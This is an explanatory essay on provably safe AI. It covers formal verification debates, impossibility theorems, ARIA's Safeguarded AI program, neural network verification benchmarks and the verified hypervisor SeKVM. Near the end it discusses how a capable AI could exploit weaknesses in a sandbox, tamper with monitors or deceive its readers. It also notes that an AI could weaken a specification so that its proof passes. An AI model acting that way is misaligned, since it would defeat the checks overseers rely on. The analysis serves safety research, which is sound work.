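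Proponents of provably safe AI also argue that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. However, an attacker and a verifier need different knowledge. Someone designing a virus needs to find one harmful sequence, while the verifier must know that an approved sequence is harmless to everyone.

DNA synthesis is the clearest test case. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI should produce only biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans, and that synthesizers should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this was like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not know what much of the DNA and RNA in the human body does, and the proof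 would also need quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. The example in Dalrymple and colleagues allows a small risk, but its world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which is the knowledge Hatfield-Dodds considers missing.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something much easier, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For example, the machine could be required to reject any order that shares a run of 50 letters with a genome on a list. An engineer could prove, without knowing any biology, that the software does this for every possible order. The machine would still accept a dangerous sequence that resembled nothing on the list. The critics are right about the difficulty of proving that DNA is harmless, but their objection has little force against a proof that a machine enforces a list.

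The same difference exists in software. Proving that no one can log in to a server without valid credentials requires a model of that server, while proving that an AI agent will never damage any server on the internet requires a model of all of them, including bugs that no one has found. Proof is therefore better suited to protecting a particular system from AI than to showing that an AI is harmless. Some supporters accept most of the practical objections but conclude that society should start rebuilding its software and hardware in a form that engineers can verify before AI attacks become more powerful. Such protections would not stop an AI that could do harm without touching the protected systems.

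### Whether verified software would be enough

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would soon be able to verify code automatically. In 2024, skeptics predicted that AI would give major help with verification against serious threats only once it was superintelligent, if at all. They accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs, but doubted that it would get better at producing models and specifications, on which human experts had already spent millions of hours. AI systems have since learned to write long machine-checked proofs, but this ability does not provide a model of human biology, so the doubt about modeling remains.

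Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one approach among several, but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some papers overstate what it can do. He says even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to be useful. NSF had expressed a similar doubt in its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems proposals. Treating a network's floating-point numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the proof but make its conclusions irrelevant. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results. Ignoring that difference is the same kind of modeling error as ignoring the size limit of integers in binary search.

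Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model doesn't remove the difficulty either, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort directly into threat modeling, asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the neural network with code instead of verifying the network. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doubts that it can outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, people would keep using learned systems for those tasks and still face the risks. The evidence so far favors Hatfield-Dodds. The tasks Tegmark and Omohundro cite to show that code can be more efficient than a neural network are basic ones, such as interpolating between data points in a few dimensions, and are far simpler than what a language model does.

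Hatfield-Dodds also considers it unstable to build AI tools instead of generally capable AI. A few lines of code would turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and sending the answer to a robot, even if every component worked as specified. Verified software is therefore no substitute for work on AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues are closer to this position than the phrase "only path" suggests. They also call for a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability, and they see value in partial successes such as verified sensors.

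### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A more fundamental objection is that verifying a highly capable AI is mathematically impossible. This objection usually starts from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given nontrivial property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a verifier V that supposedly recognizes every safe program. Someone could write a program that runs V on its own code, then misbehaves if V classifies it as safe and behaves well if V classifies it as unsafe, so V would be wrong either way.

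*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this reasoning to finite computers and to systems that modify themselves. Restricting AI to finite computers does not make a universal verifier possible, because no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations. Nor can any algorithm determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself. The paper also states that certifying one fixed, finite system is decidable by exhaustive search, although the search may be impossibly long in practice.

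The theorems therefore do not rule out a single system that engineers design together with its proof. The proof of the binary search program, for instance, is valid even though no algorithm can verify every program. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI this way, from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. For example, each layer of a simple neural network finishes in a fixed time, so a network with any finite number of layers also finishes.

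They apply the same approach to safety by adding a judge function that checks each of the network's outputs and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. The combined system always satisfies the judge, whatever the network does. An agent that calls the network in a loop might never stop, so they would also limit the number of steps. The hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want, which is the specification problem again.

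Gumbau Mezquita objects that this certifies only one version of a system, whereas an AGI may keep changing. Engineers could require a new proof before each modified version runs. The AI would then have to pause for every check, and could not take safe actions whose proofs were too complex for the checker. No one could guarantee in advance that the next version would pass, even if it were safe. These are serious drawbacks for a system that is supposed to improve itself, but they do not make it impossible to prove a particular version safe.

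Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The result concerns what a safe system can do, not whether anyone can certify it.

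In the simplest version of the proof, a program G queries an AI system A about whether G will eventually stop. If A answers yes, G runs forever; otherwise, G stops. A safe system cannot answer yes, because the answer would be false, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. An AI with a proof of safety could decline to answer, and would fail to be an AGI only under this very strict definition. Panigrahy and Sharan note that the result concerns worst cases and that looser definitions may still be useful in practice.

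### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

The largest public attempt to put these proposals into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, and will run until the end of 2027. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. ARIA planned to fund proof tools, machine learning and applications in physical systems.

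In November 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning track and moved the £18 million set aside for it, about 30 percent of the program's budget, to the proof tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the track was meant to develop would probably soon be available anyway.

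ARIA later also canceled a planned funding call for applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's program page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can obtain equally dangerous AI without one. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

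The program now builds open-source tools that help AI agents produce verified software and other designs, with cybersecurity as the first application. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires. An American precedent is DARPA's HACMS program, which Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, once led. Ammann reports that the HACMS program's verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. In 2026, ARIA invited proposals from teams that would build and verify security-critical components and teams that would test them by attacking them.

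The change of course gives each side some support. ARIA dropped the machine-learning track because AI was advancing quickly, as Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted. But it also moved from physical systems to software, where the environment is easier to model, and gave up on early agreement about gatekeepers. That fits the critics' expectations, although ARIA's stated reasons were urgency and the pace of AI progress, not a failure to model power grids or supply chains. Existing projects on physical systems will be finished, and Ammann hopes to return to such systems as the tools improve. The decision is therefore poor evidence on whether strong guarantees are possible for physical systems.

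In practice, the program is now close to what Hatfield-Dodds supports, which is using AI to write verified software as one defense among several. Ammann also treats two of the critics' concerns as open problems. One is how people who receive a proof can know that it describes the system they have, which is especially difficult when the system is a chatbot running on someone else's servers. The other is how far AI can help with verification, which Ammann writes "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are".

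## How far the funded results reach

Critics of provably safe AI say that learned models are too large to verify and that nobody can specify the properties that matter. Proponents expect AI to take over the work of writing proofs. Each claim can be partly checked against research funded by US agencies and newer work in the same fields.

### Verifying large learned models

A trained neural network is a long formula, so a verifier can in principle calculate which outputs are possible for a given set of inputs. A very small network shows the difficulty:

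y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Many networks apply it at every neuron. Suppose a is between 0.9 and 1.1, b is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the specification is y > 0.7.

Interval arithmetic calculates the range of each term separately. The first term is between 1.3 and 1.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7, so y must be between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. This bound is sound, because y never leaves that range, but it is too loose to prove y > 0.7. For y to be 0.6, a would have to be 0.9 in the first term and 1.1 in the second. Because a cancels out, y = 2b, and its true range is 0.8 to 1.2.

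*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains how a method called CROWN avoids this error. CROWN writes the bounds as linear functions of the original inputs, so the two a's cancel.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, adds refinements for neurons whose input can be positive or negative. If b can be as high as 1.2, then a − b ranges from −0.3 to 0.7, and the second ReLU is no longer a straight line. For the lower bound on y, the tool replaces the ReLU with a line that is never below it, 0.7(a − b) + 0.21. This gives y ≥ 0.3a + 1.7b − 0.21, which is at least 0.74. For the upper bound, it uses a line that is never above the ReLU, whose slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. A slope of 1 gives y ≤ 2.4, and a slope of 0 gives y ≤ 2.3, which is the true maximum. The tool searches for the best slopes automatically.

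If the specification were y > 0.75, the lower bound of 0.74 would not prove it, so the tool would split the problem into two cases. If a ≥ b, then y = 2b, which is at least 0.8. If a < b, the second term is zero and y = a + b, which is at least 1.3. Both bounds exceed 0.75, so the specification holds. The β in the tool's name refers to multipliers that bring each case's condition into the calculation. In the second case, the condition a < b raises the bound from 1.3 to 1.8, because a + b is greater than 2a.

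Each neuron that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce more than a billion. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

Reluplex, the 2017 algorithm that NSF later paid researchers to scale up, checked networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools now solve all 186 of these problems within a limit of 116 seconds each.

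The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. Only 1,982 of those solutions were proofs, and the rest were counterexamples. The networks ranged in size from 275 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million.

| Network | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
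| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The VGG16 result meets a target from DARPA's Assured Autonomy program. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* set a goal of verifying networks like VGG16 in less than an hour. The competition allowed an average of 20 minutes per problem. However, each problem concerned small changes to a single image, sometimes to a single pixel.

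The vision transformers were about 1,800 times smaller than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 problems unsolved. Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLU. The organizers had removed the easiest problems from this test but had also simplified the networks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. That result is uncertain because ACT gave wrong answers on other networks and this test contains few known counterexamples that would expose a false proof.

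Frontier language models are far beyond this range. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, almost 1,300 times as many as VGG16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested a method on the much smaller GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. For about 40 percent of samples, it reports certificates that a tiny numerical change to the input would not change the model's next token, a word or part of one. The certificates are not strict proofs, because they depend on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. Each certificate also covers only the neighborhood of one input, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of just eight tokens.

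More hardware helps with memory but not with the number of cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved the memory each processor needed by splitting the calculation between two, but the bounds became much looser in deeper networks. Another way of splitting the work kept the bounds identical and saved 34 to 39 percent of peak memory on wide networks. Some grantees have shrunk the networks instead. In its SLES project, Augusta University reported progress on small, easily verified networks and on compression.

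Tegmark and Omohundro's argument also requires a proof that a simple program can check, and the competition does not yet require one. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Many tools also ignore floating-point rounding. Hatfield-Dodds's objections therefore still apply to large models, but funded work on smaller networks has become useful. For example, Xu and Wang (2024) are applying α,β-CROWN to power grids under an FMitF grant. The tool solved 68 of 69 problems in a competition test on power flow created by other researchers.

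### Specifying properties and surroundings

For a vehicle, the safety property can be easy to state. Boeing developed an experimental system in which a neural network called TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position from camera images. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline, or |p| ≤ 1.5, where p is the distance from the centerline. The environment model is much harder to write, because it has to include every image the camera might take, and nobody can define which arrangements of pixels look like a runway.

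In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the missing definition with a second neural network. They collected 10,000 images of a 200-meter stretch of one runway in a flight simulator and reduced each to 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a generator network to produce similar images from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two represent variations such as how much of a painted dash is visible. They then joined the generator to the controller, and existing tools could verify the combined network, which had four inputs instead of 128.

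The proof divides all the positions and headings under consideration into small cells. For each cell, a verifier calculates the range of steering commands the joined network could produce. Equations for an aircraft moving at 5 meters per second then show which cells it could enter next. If no sequence of cells leads off the runway, the aircraft cannot leave it. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the center within a few seconds.

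Both proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how closely it could reproduce its training images, but those images all came from a simulation of one stretch of runway. Faster verification does not remove this limit. In the 2026 competition, nine tools solved all 60 problems based on this controller, but every result still depended on a generator's images.

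In an Assured Autonomy project, Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford University and two other partners, tested runtime monitors on Boeing's taxiing platform. The team simulated a defect in the learned component, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The test does not show how often the monitors would miss a defect the team had not anticipated. Another study under the program, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), developed measures of how much confidence to place in a learned component's position estimates, for use as evidence in a taxiing aircraft's assurance case.

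Small errors can add up as the aircraft moves, so robustness certificates for individual images would not be enough. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would make a taxiing controller fail, and found failures. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a simplified model of the aircraft's motion to derive assumptions about the perception network under which the whole system would be safe.

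SLES has also funded work on behavior over time. *Neural transition system abstraction for neural network dynamical system models*, a journal article from the Augusta project, describes how to convert a neural network model of a changing system into a transition system, a map of states and the possible moves between them. A program can then check requirements written in a temporal logic, such as "on every possible path, the tank never overflows". The result applies to a real tank only if the map includes every move the tank can make.

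The drone controller in the competition has the same weakness. Its developers used a training method from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), which NSF helped fund. The specification concerns stability, meaning the drone returns to its target state after a disturbance. But the drone's physics is modeled by another neural network that only approximates how a drone flies, so even a correct proof might not hold for the actual drone.

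Specifications are also difficult to write for language. The competition's sentence classifiers deal with medical questions and with users asking whether they are talking to a robot. For each box, the developers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, converted them all to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those points. They then checked whether the classifier would treat every point in the box alike, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 61 percent of the boxes. But most points in a box correspond to no actual sentence, and an unusual paraphrase may fall outside it. The box is therefore a poor substitute for the set of all sentences with the same meaning, even though a proof about the box can be exact.

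### The labor of proof

Before AI could help, proofs about software took years of expert work. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that verifying 9,000 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took ten person-years. At that rate, verifying a program with two million lines would take more than 2,200 person-years.

In mathematics, AI systems now write machine-checked proofs that settle long-standing open problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains why formal proof suits machine learning. A model writes a proof, a checker such as Lean accepts or rejects it without human grading, and developers train the model further on the accepted proofs. The same approach works for software written in languages such as Dafny that have automatic verifiers.

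Software proofs pose their own difficulties because they often depend on facts about one particular system and models have few good examples to learn from, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). That project combines language models with a theorem prover to construct proofs about seL4. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) also applies language models to seL4. This kind of system once took experts a decade of combined work. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines whether language models can fix issues in real software with machine-checked proofs.

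AI can also write the verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to create Vibecheck, a neural-network verifier, in two months. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 3,108 problems in the 2026 competition, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, whose underlying research goes back to 2018. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, which is good test evidence that it is reliable but does not prove that it is correct.

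When proofs take less effort to produce, it becomes practical to verify more software and to verify it again after each change. But a proof does not ensure that the specification is right. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a verified sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The engineer must also require the output to contain exactly the same entries as the input. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, it may get the proof accepted by making the specification too weak.

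AI can suggest missing requirements and search for such loopholes, but someone still has to decide whether the specification expresses what people want. Progress so far supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI would take over much of the proving, but it does not settle the skeptics' doubts about environment models.

### Verifying the software around a model

Engineers can avoid the problem of a model's size by verifying the software that confines it. The strongest example is a verified version of the Linux hypervisor KVM. Columbia Engineering lists FMitF award 1918400 among the project's sources of funding.

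KVM and the Linux code around it come to more than two million lines. Li and colleagues moved the code that controls access to virtual machines' data into a core of 3,800 lines, about 0.2 percent of the total, and verified only that core. They assumed that an attacker may control everything else, including the main Linux kernel. The proof took two person-years in the proof assistant Coq, now Rocq. The resulting hypervisor, SeKVM, keeps KVM's features and runs only modestly slower on real workloads.

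Li and colleagues proved that SeKVM protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data. Confidentiality means that changing only machine A's private data does not change how the other machines or the untrusted Linux code behave. Integrity means that nothing the other machines or Linux do can change how A works with its own private data. The security definition makes an exception for data that a machine releases deliberately, such as an encrypted message.

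Even a brief error can break confidentiality. Suppose the hypervisor links machine B to a page of machine A's private memory, then corrects the link in the next instruction. The final state is right, but another processor running B could read the page before the correction. Some earlier proof methods would have accepted this code because they treated the two instructions as a single step. Li and colleagues developed a method that accounts for the state between them.

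They found most of the bugs in their first version only when they tried to prove the security properties. Proving that the code matched its detailed specification had not been enough, because that specification could itself be insecure. This is practical evidence that specifications need checking too.

An advanced AI running inside one of SeKVM's virtual machines might find an unknown bug in Linux and take control of everything outside the verified core. Under the proof's assumptions, it still could not read or alter another virtual machine's private data, however capable it was, because the proof covers anything the software in a virtual machine might do. The same protection would help keep an attacker elsewhere on the computer from stealing the AI's parameters.

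The proof's assumptions leave several weaknesses that a very capable AI might look for. Li and colleagues trust the compiler, Coq and their model of the hardware. They exclude side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. NSF later funded a second project to improve the hardware model. In its description, Columbia University's *FMitF*, the researchers acknowledge that existing verified systems rely on oversimplified hardware models.

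The proof also does not restrict what an AI does through permitted connections. An AI with internet access could attack other computers or deceive the person reading its answers without violating confidentiality or integrity on its own server. The proof does not guarantee that other virtual machines will keep running if the AI takes over the untrusted code. Confidentiality could make oversight harder, because monitoring software in that untrusted code could not read the AI's private memory. The company would need to either put a monitor inside the AI's virtual machine, where the AI might tamper with it, or inspect only the data that leaves.
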